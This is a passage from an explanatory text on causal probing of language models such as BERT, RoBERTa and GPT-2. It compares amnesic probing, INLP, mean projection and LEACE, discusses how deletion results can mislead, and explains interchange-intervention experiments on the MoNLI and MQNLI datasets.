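Such results can be fragile. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and the comparison with random removal reversed in two of them. For coarse part of speech, removing the property still lowered accuracy more than random removal did, to 73.0% against 90.2%. For fine part of speech, accuracy was 14.6% after removing the property but only 4.9% after random removal. For dependency labels, the figures were 8.7% and 4.7%. INLP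 starts its probes from random weights, and for fine part of speech it happened to need 17 rounds instead of the original 13, which raised the number of directions removed from 585 to 765.

At such counts, removing the same number of random directions can erase more of the state than INLP does, because the directions INLP learns can overlap. In another version of the replication, 900 learned directions for fine part of speech eliminated only 440 independent ones. Random directions almost never overlap like this, so removing 900 of them wipes out the entire state. Newer methods avoid the problem by removing one direction per label, and with them, removing either property did more damage than the control.

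### Does a better probe score mean a more important variable?

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well probes read a property and how much removing it hurt the model's performance. The rank correlation had an absolute value of about 0.09 (p = 0.87), where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that probe scores can't support claims about behaviour.

The lack of correlation between probe accuracy and importance adds little to the result for phrase boundaries. With only six properties, even a fairly strong relation could go undetected. The measure of importance, accuracy lost, is also doubtful, because it ranks the six properties in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed. If we subtract the loss from random removal before ranking the properties, dependency labels drop from first place to fourth, and the correlation with probe accuracy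 rises to about 0.58. This could still easily be chance, but the two quantities no longer look unrelated. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because INLP removed a different share of the state for each.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a similar experiment on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Instead of directions, they deleted attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention component, and they removed 96 of the model's 144 heads each time. For each of five linguistic properties, they found the 96 heads that best preserved the model's ability to report it, deleted them, and measured the prediction loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. Deleting 96 random heads raised the loss by 3.52. Deleting the heads for a property raised it by 3.62 for semantic roles (who did what to whom), the smallest increase, and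 by 4.22 for entity labels, the largest.

Li and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't reflect importance. But four of their five properties keep the same order whether ranked by accuracy or by importance. Only part of speech moves, from first in accuracy to third in importance. Most of the damage also came from removing so many heads, regardless of which ones. Together the two studies show that a probe score is an unreliable guide to importance, though it may still be somewhat informative.

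### Hiding the word

BERT can mostly copy the target word when it is visible. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiments with the word hidden, as in pretraining, which lowered the starting accuracy to 57%.

Removing coarse part of speech again lowered accuracy, to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. Removing phrase boundaries now also lowered accuracy, by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. These effects are small but in the expected direction, so the earlier null result applies to a visible word at the last layer and not to BERT in general. For dependency labels, INLP collected 820 directions, more than the state has dimensions, so both the removal and its control erased the whole state, and accuracy was 4.7% in each case.

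Restoring the labels is less informative here. Restoring coarse part-of-speech labels raised accuracy at predicting hidden words to 66.5%, well above the original 57%, but being told that a hidden word is a determiner would help anyone guess it. A probe could read the part of speech of hidden words with only 84.4% accuracy, so the restored labels contained more information than INLP had removed.

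The damage also varied greatly between kinds of words:

| Hidden word | Accuracy before | After removing coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% |
| Determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% |
| Particle | 96.4% | 18.7% |
| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% |

Conjunctions, determiners and particles belong to small, closed sets, so knowing the part of speech leaves few possible words. It helps much less with nouns, which number in the thousands. BERT's errors after the removal fit this explanation. It replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final" in some sentences, and across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. Breaking down the results this way gives some indication of what the information does for the network, which a single accuracy figure can't.

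### Deleting at earlier layers

When researchers delete a variable at one layer, later layers may rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing coarse part of speech at one layer and training new probes on the layers after it. When the word was visible, removal lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points in the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points in the upper layers. When the word was hidden, later probes never got above 42.1% accuracy after removal at layer 2. If deleting a variable at an early layer does no harm, the network may simply have recovered it from what INLP left.

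The researchers also measured how much more each deletion hurt word prediction than random removal at the same layer. With the word visible, deleting coarse part of speech hurt most at layer 11, by 41 points more than random removal, although probes could read it with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. With the word hidden, deleting it hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Effect sizes can't be compared between the visible and hidden versions because INLP removed different numbers of directions in each.

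These layer results are easier to interpret when the task strictly requires the variable. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to verb agreement. To complete "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go" because the subject, "boy", is singular. Deleting grammatical number at the subject reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, and deleting it at the blank reduced accuracy only after layer 9. We would expect this if the network moves the information from the subject to the blank between those layers.

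Lasri and colleagues also found that removing directions learned from verbs did no harm at the subject noun, and removing directions learned from nouns did no harm at the blank. The damage therefore came from deleting the right encoding at the right place, not from projection itself.

### From deleting to changing

Even in this experiment, the deletion shows that BERT needs number, but not that setting number to singular would produce a singular verb. Testing that requires changing the value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) changes a different variable, whether a word lies inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb lies outside the clause and should agree with "skater". If BERT follows the grammar, changing its state at the blank to encode "inside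 the clause" should push it towards agreeing with "officers".

They found the relevant directions with INLP, but reversed the state's components along those directions where necessary instead of removing the components. In the standard small BERT, changing the variable to "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points. Changes along random directions had no systematic effect. The predicted effect appeared only when they intervened in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8 of 12, although probes could read the variable with high accuracy in every layer. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports that interventions that change a value tend to be more reliable than those that delete it.

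## When does deletion give the wrong answer?

Deleting a variable can leave a network's accuracy unchanged even though the network needs the variable, and it can ruin the accuracy of a network that never used it. Both errors are hard to notice unless we already know what the correct answer depends on. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues therefore tried amnesic probing on a logical task whose answer depends on exactly two features, and found that deleting both made almost no difference to accuracy.

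### Deleting everything the answer depends on

The NLI_XY dataset extends the negation task. The premise and hypothesis differ in one noun phrase, and the hypothesis's phrase is more general than the premise's, more specific, or unrelated to it. The context around the phrase is upward or downward monotone. The premise entails the hypothesis in only two of the six combinations, when the hypothesis has a more general phrase in an upward context or a more specific phrase in a downward one. The dataset combines the two features independently, so neither predicts the other.

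The main experiments used RoBERTa. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI alone, it scored 57% on NLI_XY. A version trained further on HELP, a dataset of monotonicity inferences, reached 79.8%, and another, labelled "double-finetuning", reached about 80.1%. Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the last layer's state at the first position, the only state that the classification head uses to produce the answer. They deleted the relation between the phrases, the monotonicity of the context, the six-way combination of the two, and finally the correct label.

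| Deleted variable | HELP model: probe before | Probe after | Change in task accuracy | Double-finetuning model: probe before | Probe after | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.06 | 62.7% | 26.2% | +0.11 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.09 | 89.8% | 46.5% | 0.00 |
| Combination | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.32 | 57.6% | 8.1% | −1.67 |
| Correct label | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.57 | 82.8% | 57.9% | −16.53 |

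Deletion lowered the accuracy of monotonicity probes on the HELP model by 46 points, but it lowered the model's own accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Under the usual interpretation of amnesic probing, this would mean that neither feature affects the model's predictions, and that the model's representation of the correct answer doesn't affect them either.

### Why the accuracy survived

The results for single features may just reflect where the features were deleted. Like the bracket networks, the model may have stopped using both features before the last layer, where only unused traces of them remained.

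This can't explain the other two rows. The correct label still matters at the last layer, since the head has to output it. Each of the six combinations has only one correct label, so deleting the combination should also delete the label. If the average state is the same for all six combinations, it is also the same for "entailment" and "no entailment".

The model may have used a shortcut that bypasses both features. Rozanova and colleagues think this is unlikely because the states separate the features' values so clearly. A shortcut's answer would also have to reach the head, so deleting the label should have disabled the shortcut too.

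They think it more likely that INLP removed too little. RoBERTa's states have 1,024 dimensions, and INLP removes only a few directions per round for a variable with two or three values. Removing similarly small numbers of random directions also had no effect, so the random control couldn't distinguish a variable that matters from one that doesn't. But the small number of directions isn't enough to explain the result, because if the head read the label only along a single direction, deleting that direction would reduce it to guessing. A small deletion is harmless only if the head can still get the answer from what remains.

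After the label was deleted, the HELP model still answered 78% of the examples correctly, while a newly trained linear probe was correct on only 41%. It is hard to see how a linear head could have reached 78%, because it is itself a linear probe for the label and would have had to use information that the trained probe failed to find.

Rozanova and colleagues set non-linear information aside on the grounds that the final classification layer is linear, but RoBERTa's standard classification head is non-linear. The head multiplies the state by one matrix, applies tanh (an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1) and then multiplies by a second matrix. Its code appears in a Hugging Face forum question, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?* Hugging Face's library uses this head for RoBERTa's sentence classifiers, although the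 accompanying description calls it "a linear layer".

Such a head can read information that linear probes miss. Suppose one number in the state, h, is equally often 2 or −2 when the answer is "entailment", and 0 when it isn't. The average of h is 0 in both groups, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives it no weight. But tanh(h + 1) − tanh(h − 1) is about 0.23 when h is 2 or −2 and about 1.52 when h is 0, so two tanh units are enough to tell the groups apart.

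No one has shown that the HELP model encodes the label this way, but training an MLP probe on the altered states would be a simple test. INLP may also have failed to remove all the linear information it targets. Some of the later probes score well below chance, such as 8% for a variable with six values, and a probe that does worse than chance is still picking up some information. The double-finetuning model gives another reason to doubt that INLP worked. Deleting its label lowered performance by 16.5 points, but deleting the combination, which should also have removed the label, lowered it by only 1.7.

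*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measured this kind of failure in BERT's last layer on subject-verb agreement. It used separate probes, trained on intact states, to check whether they gave singular and plural equal probability after the deletion. On a scale where 1 means complete removal, INLP scored 0.33 at its most reliable setting. Reversing the variable with the same kind of linear classifiers scored 1.00. The low score may be partly an artefact of the checking probes, which were never trained on anything like the altered states because no real sentence has a noun without grammatical number.

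### Keeping the directions instead

Rozanova and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. Mnestic probing keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else. With the probe direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and the state h = (2, 1) from the earlier example, amnesic probing leaves (0.8, −0.6), while mnestic probing keeps (1.2, 1.6). They fed the kept part to the head and measured how fast accuracy recovered as they added the directions from each round of INLP in turn.

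Accuracy rose almost at once for the label and the combination, and nearly as sharply for the relation. For monotonicity, it rose little faster than with random directions, so the researchers do not conclude that the model relies on it. Three random directions could restore full accuracy or leave it far lower, depending on the draw, so a single random draw is a poor baseline. How steadily accuracy rises is better evidence than how high it is at any one step.

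The weak result for monotonicity is not evidence against its use. Each value of monotonicity occurs with both answers, and if more general and more specific phrases are equally common, monotonicity alone does not help predict the label. Even a network that followed the rule perfectly would do badly on a state that held only monotonicity. The relation alone does help, because unrelated phrases never give entailment. The ranking from mnestic probing thus matches how well each variable predicts the answer on its own, and we would see the same ranking whether or not the network had used the two variables to reach its answer.

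### Harming a network that ignores the variable

The opposite error arises when a probe picks up more than its target variable. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a linear probe may use main-task features even when the target variable's own features would give it 100% accuracy.

For example, each state could consist of two numbers, t and c, with four equally common cases. The task depends only on the sign of t, and the variable we want to delete depends only on the sign of c.

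| State (t, c) | Variable | After one round of INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 3) | yes | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | no | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, −3) | no | (2, −2) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

A probe that reads only c sorts all four states correctly, and the nearest states are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights t and c equally also sorts them correctly, but every state is 1.41 away from its boundary. Standard training methods produce the second probe because its margin is wider. INLP therefore projects out that probe's direction, which sets t to 0 in two of the four cases. A classifier that reads only t never used the variable, yet it now has to guess in those two cases. A new probe can still partly read the variable from the projected states, so INLP can run a second round,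 which moves all four states to (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real data with RoBERTa. They trained a classifier to detect contradiction in MultiNLI, using only examples with the same value of a second variable, negation (whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "never"). This classifier had no reason to use negation, so deleting negation should not have harmed it. They then deleted negation with INLP, using samples in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. The classifier fell to random guessing unless the two were uncorrelated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

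The controls from amnesic probing would probably not catch this. Removing random directions usually damages the task's features less than removing the slanted probe's direction, so the comparison would make the variable look important. Restoring the negation labels would also mislead. If negation and contradiction coincide in 80% of the examples, a retrained output layer can get 80% right from the negation label alone, and the recovery would look like proof that accuracy had dropped because negation was missing.

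### Deleting without a trained probe

Mean projection and LEACE, shown in the last two columns of the table, don't require training a probe. Mean projection (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) averages the states for each value of the variable and projects out the difference between the averages. In the example, the averages are (0, 2) for "yes" and (0, −2) for "no", so mean projection removes only c.

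Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if two groups have the same average state, no linear probe can distinguish them with a lower loss than it could get by making the same prediction for every input. This is because a linear probe's average score over a group equals its score on the group's average state, so groups with equal average states get the same average score. The proof covers all convex losses, including those used to train ordinary linear classifiers. They also proved the converse, that if no linear probe can beat a constant prediction, the groups' average states must be equal.

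Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance:

edited state = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the average state, and W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the directions that correlate with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE subtracts t + c from the second number. It computes the amount to subtract using the same slanted direction as the probe, but subtracts only along c, so t is preserved. The average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for mean projection.

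The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the edit, and it doesn't cover non-linear functions of the states, such as RoBERTa's head. It also applies to average loss, not accuracy. A few extreme states can pull a group's average far from its typical members, so a linear classifier may still classify most of the typical states correctly after the deletion.

In practice, the new methods do much less damage. Belrose and colleagues deleted part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags readable above the baseline, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so an experimenter would draw different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech depending on the method.

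The smaller edits also make it possible to delete a variable at every layer in turn, so that later layers can't rebuild it. Doing this in the language model LLaMA 7B raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older method with the same guarantee but larger edits raised the loss to 3.24. The model's predictions depended on something in the deleted directions, but the size of the increase depends partly on the deletion method.

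In their June 2025 replication of amnesic probing, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried both methods. BERT's accuracy at naming a visible word was 94.1% before any deletion:

| Deleted property | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE | Labels restored after INLP | Labels restored after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
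| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 96.6% | 96.8% |

Mean projection and LEACE removed only 12 to 45 directions, and removing as many random ones left accuracy at about 94%. All three properties therefore passed the random control, and restoring the labels fully recovered accuracy. But the effects were far smaller than with INLP. Deleting dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP, so most of the earlier damage came from the loss of other information. Fine part of speech also replaced dependency labels as the property whose deletion lowered accuracy the most. These figures come from single runs on three properties, but they show that deleting a few directions can have a clear effect. This is further evidence that the small number of directions alone can't explain the null results on NLI_XY.

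When a variable is correlated with the network's answer, any method that deletes the variable with a linear edit can delete the answer too. Suppose a state encodes only the answer, as 1 or −1, and a variable with the same two possible values matches the answer on 80% of inputs. The average state is then 0.6 when the variable is 1 and −0.6 when it is −1. A linear edit can make these averages equal only by deleting the answer, even though the state has no separate encoding of the variable.

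*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this conflict. If a two-valued variable correlates with a two-valued task label, no edit can equalise the averages for the variable's two values both overall and among inputs with the same label, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. The paper proposes a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences within each label. In chest X-ray data, where the presence of a chest tube correlates strongly with the diagnosis, this variant recovered most of the task accuracy lost under ordinary LEACE. So when the variable and the answer are correlated, the drop in task accuracy after deletion is a poor measure of how much the network uses the variable, unless the experimenter balances the data or deletes the variable within each answer.

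### Copies and backups

Even a clean deletion can miss a variable that the network stores more than once. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe a state with two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. If the probe learns from the second copy and the network uses only the first, an edit guided by the probe has no effect. Real states are similarly redundant. In a BERT fine-tuned for NLI, the full state carried an estimated 2.8 units of information about each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, while the first half alone carried 2.3 and the second half 2.7. Tucker and colleagues trained probes with a random part of the input switched off in every batch, which forces them to use all the copies. Edits guided by these probes changed the output of some models on which edits guided by ordinary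 probes had no effect.

INLP can remove multiple copies of a variable within one state, because the next round finds any copy the last one missed. It can't remove copies at other positions or in later components. On NLI_XY, however, the head reads a single state, so copies elsewhere couldn't have preserved the answer.

A backup is harder to find than a copy, because it may do nothing until the main component fails. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Removing her throw would not change the outcome, because Billy's rock would break the bottle instead.

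When GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", one group of attention heads copies the name "Mary" to the output, and other heads take over if that group fails. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each group's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong one disappeared. The primary heads scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the heads that normally copy the name appeared almost irrelevant. The researchers then repeated the test while holding other, later components at their original values so that these couldn't compensate. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

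An experimenter who suspects a particular backup can disable it together with the main component. Finding unknown backups takes many more tests, since GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and a variable may have more than one backup. Holding later components fixed doesn't always help either. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this in their method for finding the heads responsible for a task, the results got worse on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3 1.7B, it improved one of three measures but worsened the other two.

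Deletion can also harm tasks other than the one being tested. On Qwen3, removing the heads that one existing method found badly damaged the target task in four cases out of five. But in three of the five, it did more harm, on average, to the model's other tasks than to the target. A large drop in accuracy may therefore mean that the deletion broke something the whole network depends on.

### What a null and a positive result permit

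If accuracy doesn't change, we may conclude that the later layers can do without whatever the deletion removed at that location. We can conclude the same about the variable only if we know the experiment could have detected a dependence on it. Deleting the correct label is a good test because the last layer has to hold the label in some form, so accuracy should fall. The HELP model failed this test, losing only 1.6 points, so its null results for monotonicity and the relation are very weak evidence. The double-finetuning model lost 16.5 points, so its null results are somewhat better evidence that the head no longer needs the two features separately. Neither model's results show whether earlier layers used them.

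If accuracy falls by more than it does in the random control, something in the deleted directions mattered. To attribute the drop to the variable, we also need data in which the variable doesn't correlate with the answer, a deletion that changes little else, and a check that the same procedure doesn't harm a network known to ignore the variable. The four-case negation task can meet the first condition. When its cases are equally common, *lexrel* agrees with the answer exactly half the time, so equalising the average states for *lexrel*'s two values doesn't require deleting the answer. If LEACE still lowered accuracy when all three conditions were met, we could say that the network needed the linear encoding of *lexrel* at that location.

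## What does swapping the variable between two inputs show?

After a deletion, *lexrel* has no value, so the logical rule gives no answer to compare with the network's. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the value instead, using a state that the network computed for a different input. The rule then gives an answer for every pair of inputs, which they can compare with the network's. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, or swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the same operation as activation patching.

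### How a swap works

A swap requires a location in the network and two inputs, called the base and the source. While the network processes the base, the experimenter replaces its state at that location with the state the source produces there.

1. Run the network on the source and save the state at the location.
2. Run the network on the base, overwrite the state at that location with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run.
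3. Make the same change in the logical program, by giving *lexrel* the value it has for the source and then computing the answer for the base.
4. Compare the network's answer with the program's.

Suppose the base goes from "not trees" to "not elms", which is an entailment, and the source goes from "pugs" to "dogs". *Lexrel* is "general to specific" in the base and "specific to general" in the source. When the source's value replaces the base's, the program still reverses it because of the "not" in the base, so its answer changes from entailment to neutral. The swap succeeds if the network's answer also changes to neutral.

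Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a formula that amounts to this:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ N(b; L ← L(s)) = P(b; Z ← Z(s)) ]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base b and a source s. N(b; L ← L(s)) is the network's answer to the base when the state at location L comes from the source, and P(b; Z ← Z(s)) is the program's answer to the base when the value of Z comes from the source. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The order of a pair matters because the base keeps its own "not". If the IIA is 1 over all ordered pairs, a program with Z as its only intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so researchers usually test a sample.

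Passing this test by accident is much harder than showing an effect of deletion. Suppose overwriting a state broke the network, so that it answered "neutral" to everything. In a deletion experiment, accuracy would drop sharply, which could look like evidence that the network used the variable. In a swap experiment, this network would fail whenever the rule required "entailment".

The network also produced the replacement state itself, whereas a projection may create a state unlike any that occurs normally. But the rest of the run still comes from the base, so real inputs may never produce the combination. The replacement also contains everything else in the source's state at that location, such as what the sentence was about. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable there.

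### Word relation, negation or final answer?

The base input is "holding flowers, so holding plants", and its correct answer is "entailment". Four sources about pugs and dogs cover all the combinations of *lexrel* and "not". The second column of the table gives the program's answer after the swap, which the network would also give if the location held *lexrel*. The other columns give the network's answer if the location held something else.

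| Source | *lexrel* (program) | Final answer | "Not" | Nothing the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pug, so dog | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| dog, so pug | neutral | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| not pug, so not dog | entailment | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| not dog, so not pug | neutral | entailment | neutral | entailment |

Each of the last three columns agrees with the program on exactly two sources. The same holds for every other base, so if the four combinations are equally common, all three locations have an IIA of 50%.

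An inert location gets half the pairs right because half of them require no change. In general, its IIA is the share of pairs for which the program's answer stays the same, which can be well above half for other tasks. Researchers therefore need a separate score for the pairs whose answer should change, on which an inert location scores zero.

A location that holds the final answer also gets half of these pairs right, so the separate score is not enough to rule it out. Swapping such a location gives the base the source's answer. This matches the program when both inputs contain "not" or neither does, and fails when only one does. In a test using only sentences without "not", a location holding the final answer would therefore score 100%, just like one holding *lexrel*. Only pairs that differ in negation can distinguish the two. If only the negation differs, swapping *lexrel* should leave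 the network's answer unchanged, although the source has a different answer. If the word relation differs as well, the swap should change the network's answer, although the source and base have the same answer.

A perfect score for the final answer is also easy to get and is weak evidence about how the network computes it. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10. A program whose only intermediate variable was the complete sum had a perfect IIA at every layer, even though other swaps indicated that the network had not yet added anything in the first four layers. The swaps replaced a large learned part of the states at all positions, which in the early layers was enough to carry over the three numbers themselves. The network then added the source's numbers instead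 of the base's.

### Correct answers, failed swaps

A network can answer every input correctly and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure* illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q" using two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.

| p | q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
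| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The proposed program stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. We can test whether h₁ plays the role of p by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. After the swap, the program has p = 1 and q = 1, so it returns "true". The network has h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives exactly 0, so it returns "false". h₁ also carries a little of q, and the network's correct output on (1, 1) depends on the small contributions that each unit makes outside its proposed role. No input produces this pair of values, so ordinary testing would never reveal the mismatch.

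Thirteen of the 16 ordered pairs succeed, an IIA of 81.25%, and the second unit has the same score. This is only slightly better than an inert location, which would score 75% because only four of the 16 pairs require the output to change. The network gets two of those four right.

### Seven million swaps on the negation task

Geiger and colleagues (2020) ran swaps on the negation task. Their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 examples, 1,202 of them with "not". They took sentences from the general NLI dataset, replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one, and used each resulting pair in both orders, so each value of *lexrel* and each answer occur in exactly half the examples.

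They tested the BERT model that scored 2.2% on negated examples before fine-tuning on them and 90.0% afterward. The 90.0% comes from 200 held-out examples, 152 of which involve the word "dog" or "building", so it covers a narrow range of vocabulary.

They considered 36 locations, the 12 layers at each of three tokens: the replaced word in the premise, the replaced word in the hypothesis, and the special first token from which BERT's classifier computes the answer. Small linear probes recovered *lexrel* with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 locations, all except the first two layers at the first token. The probes also recovered the final answer at 32 locations. These results hardly narrow down where BERT might use *lexrel*, and at most locations they don't distinguish the variable from the answer.

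Swapping every example with every other at all 36 locations would have taken more than 250 million runs. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran a random selection of swaps at each location and chose the most promising location, layer 3 at the hypothesis word. They then ran all of the roughly seven million swaps there.

They looked for sets of examples within which every swap succeeded, rather than reporting an overall IIA. To find these sets, they treated each example as a point and connected two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. A set of points that are all connected to each other is called a clique, and within it BERT behaves exactly as the program predicts.

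Finding the largest clique in a graph this size is impractical, so they used a greedy search. It first discarded examples with few successful swaps that changed the answer, and then those with few successful swaps of any kind, until only a clique remained. The four cliques they report have 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, and many swaps in each changed BERT's answer.

### Is a clique of 98 surprising?

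Choosing the examples after seeing the results could make a useless location look good. Geiger and colleagues address this by calculating how many cliques would arise if each pair of examples had a 50% chance of being connected, independently of the others. The expected number with k examples is

(number of ways to choose k examples from 2,678) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

The formula gives about 0.6 for k = 18 and less than 10⁻⁸ for any k above 20. It counts every possible set, so it already allows for the search among examples. The researchers also chose among 36 locations and ten search settings, but multiplying 10⁻⁸ by 360 still gives less than 4 × 10⁻⁶. The 50% figure overstates how often chance would connect a pair, because a connection requires success in both directions. If swaps gave random answers, only a quarter of the pairs would be connected.

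Luck therefore doesn't plausibly explain the 98 examples. But a location that holds something other than *lexrel* also produces cliques, and these can be much larger. At an inert location, all 1,339 examples with the same *lexrel* form a clique, because no swap among them should change the answer. Geiger and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the set to contain both values of *lexrel*. At a location that holds only the final answer, all 1,476 examples without "not" form a clique. This set meets the requirement because it contains both values, and about half of its swaps change the answer.

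BERT's largest clique is far smaller, so layer 3 at the hypothesis word doesn't hold either *lexrel* or the final answer in the same usable form for all of MoNLI. For the 98 examples, though, we can't decide between the two without knowing how many contain "not", which the paper doesn't report. If the set has a good share of both negated and non-negated examples, it is strong evidence for *lexrel* on those examples, but if almost all are of one kind, the final answer would explain the result equally well.

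The clique's examples contain only 13 of the 69 more specific words in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that the clique covers a coherent area of meaning, but we might also find closely related words if the location held only the identity of the hypothesis word. If the base is "elm, so tree" and the source is "tree, so oak", copying "oak" into the base gives "elm, so oak", which is neutral, as the program predicts. Copying "tree" into the source gives "tree, so tree", which is an entailment, again as predicted. With unrelated words, copying the hypothesis word would soon give results that differ from the program's predictions.

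This alternative is plausible. In a 2023 experiment modelled on MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues swapped a learned part of the state and reached an IIA of 100% for the word relation. They then found that this part consisted of separate representations of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how a selected set of inputs can hide the difference between two variables. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. About 78% of swaps at one middle-layer location had the effect expected if that location held the final answer. They then searched for a large set of inputs in which swaps between at least 98% of pairs had that effect. In nearly all of these inputs, "A and B" was false, so the final answer was simply C. Within this set, a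 location that held only C would look as if it held the final answer.

We can check this explanation against the overall score. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a location that holds only C should agree with the program on about 81% of random pairs. It disagrees only when C is false in the source input and "A and B" differs between the two inputs.

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the well-behaved set. It succeeded using only the truth values of A, B and C, which suggests that the network really does compute differently on inputs inside and outside the set. The MoNLI study has no comparable test. Its cliques describe examples the researchers had already swapped, with no rule for predicting which new sentences BERT would treat the same way.

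### Sentences with several quantifiers

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied swaps to Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a much harder dataset. Its sentences follow a fixed template with quantifiers such as "every", "some" and "no", optional adjectives and adverbs, and optional negation. For example, the premise "every baker eats no bread" contradicts the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread". The program that labels the data works up a tree, finding the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the two sentences.

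The fine-tuned BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set. An LSTM, an older design that processes one word at a time, reached 46.3%, and BERT's architecture without pretraining reached about 49.1%.

The researchers tested the tree one relation at a time. For each of 13 relations, they wrote a simpler program with that relation as its only intermediate variable, then searched dozens of locations in BERT for the best match. At each location, they used 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs.

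Two sentences contradict each other if the subject of one is "some happy baker", the subject of the other is "no baker", and the rest is the same. The first noun phrase is more specific than the second. If a swap makes the first more general than the second, as in "some baker" and "no happy baker", the correct label becomes neutral. Geiger and colleagues call a pair of inputs impactful if the swap changes the program's answer like this. Many swaps in MQNLI are not impactful, because the new relation leads to the same label or the two inputs already had the same relation.

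They again measured the size of the largest clique, and required it to contain at least one impactful pair. These are the results for some of the relations:

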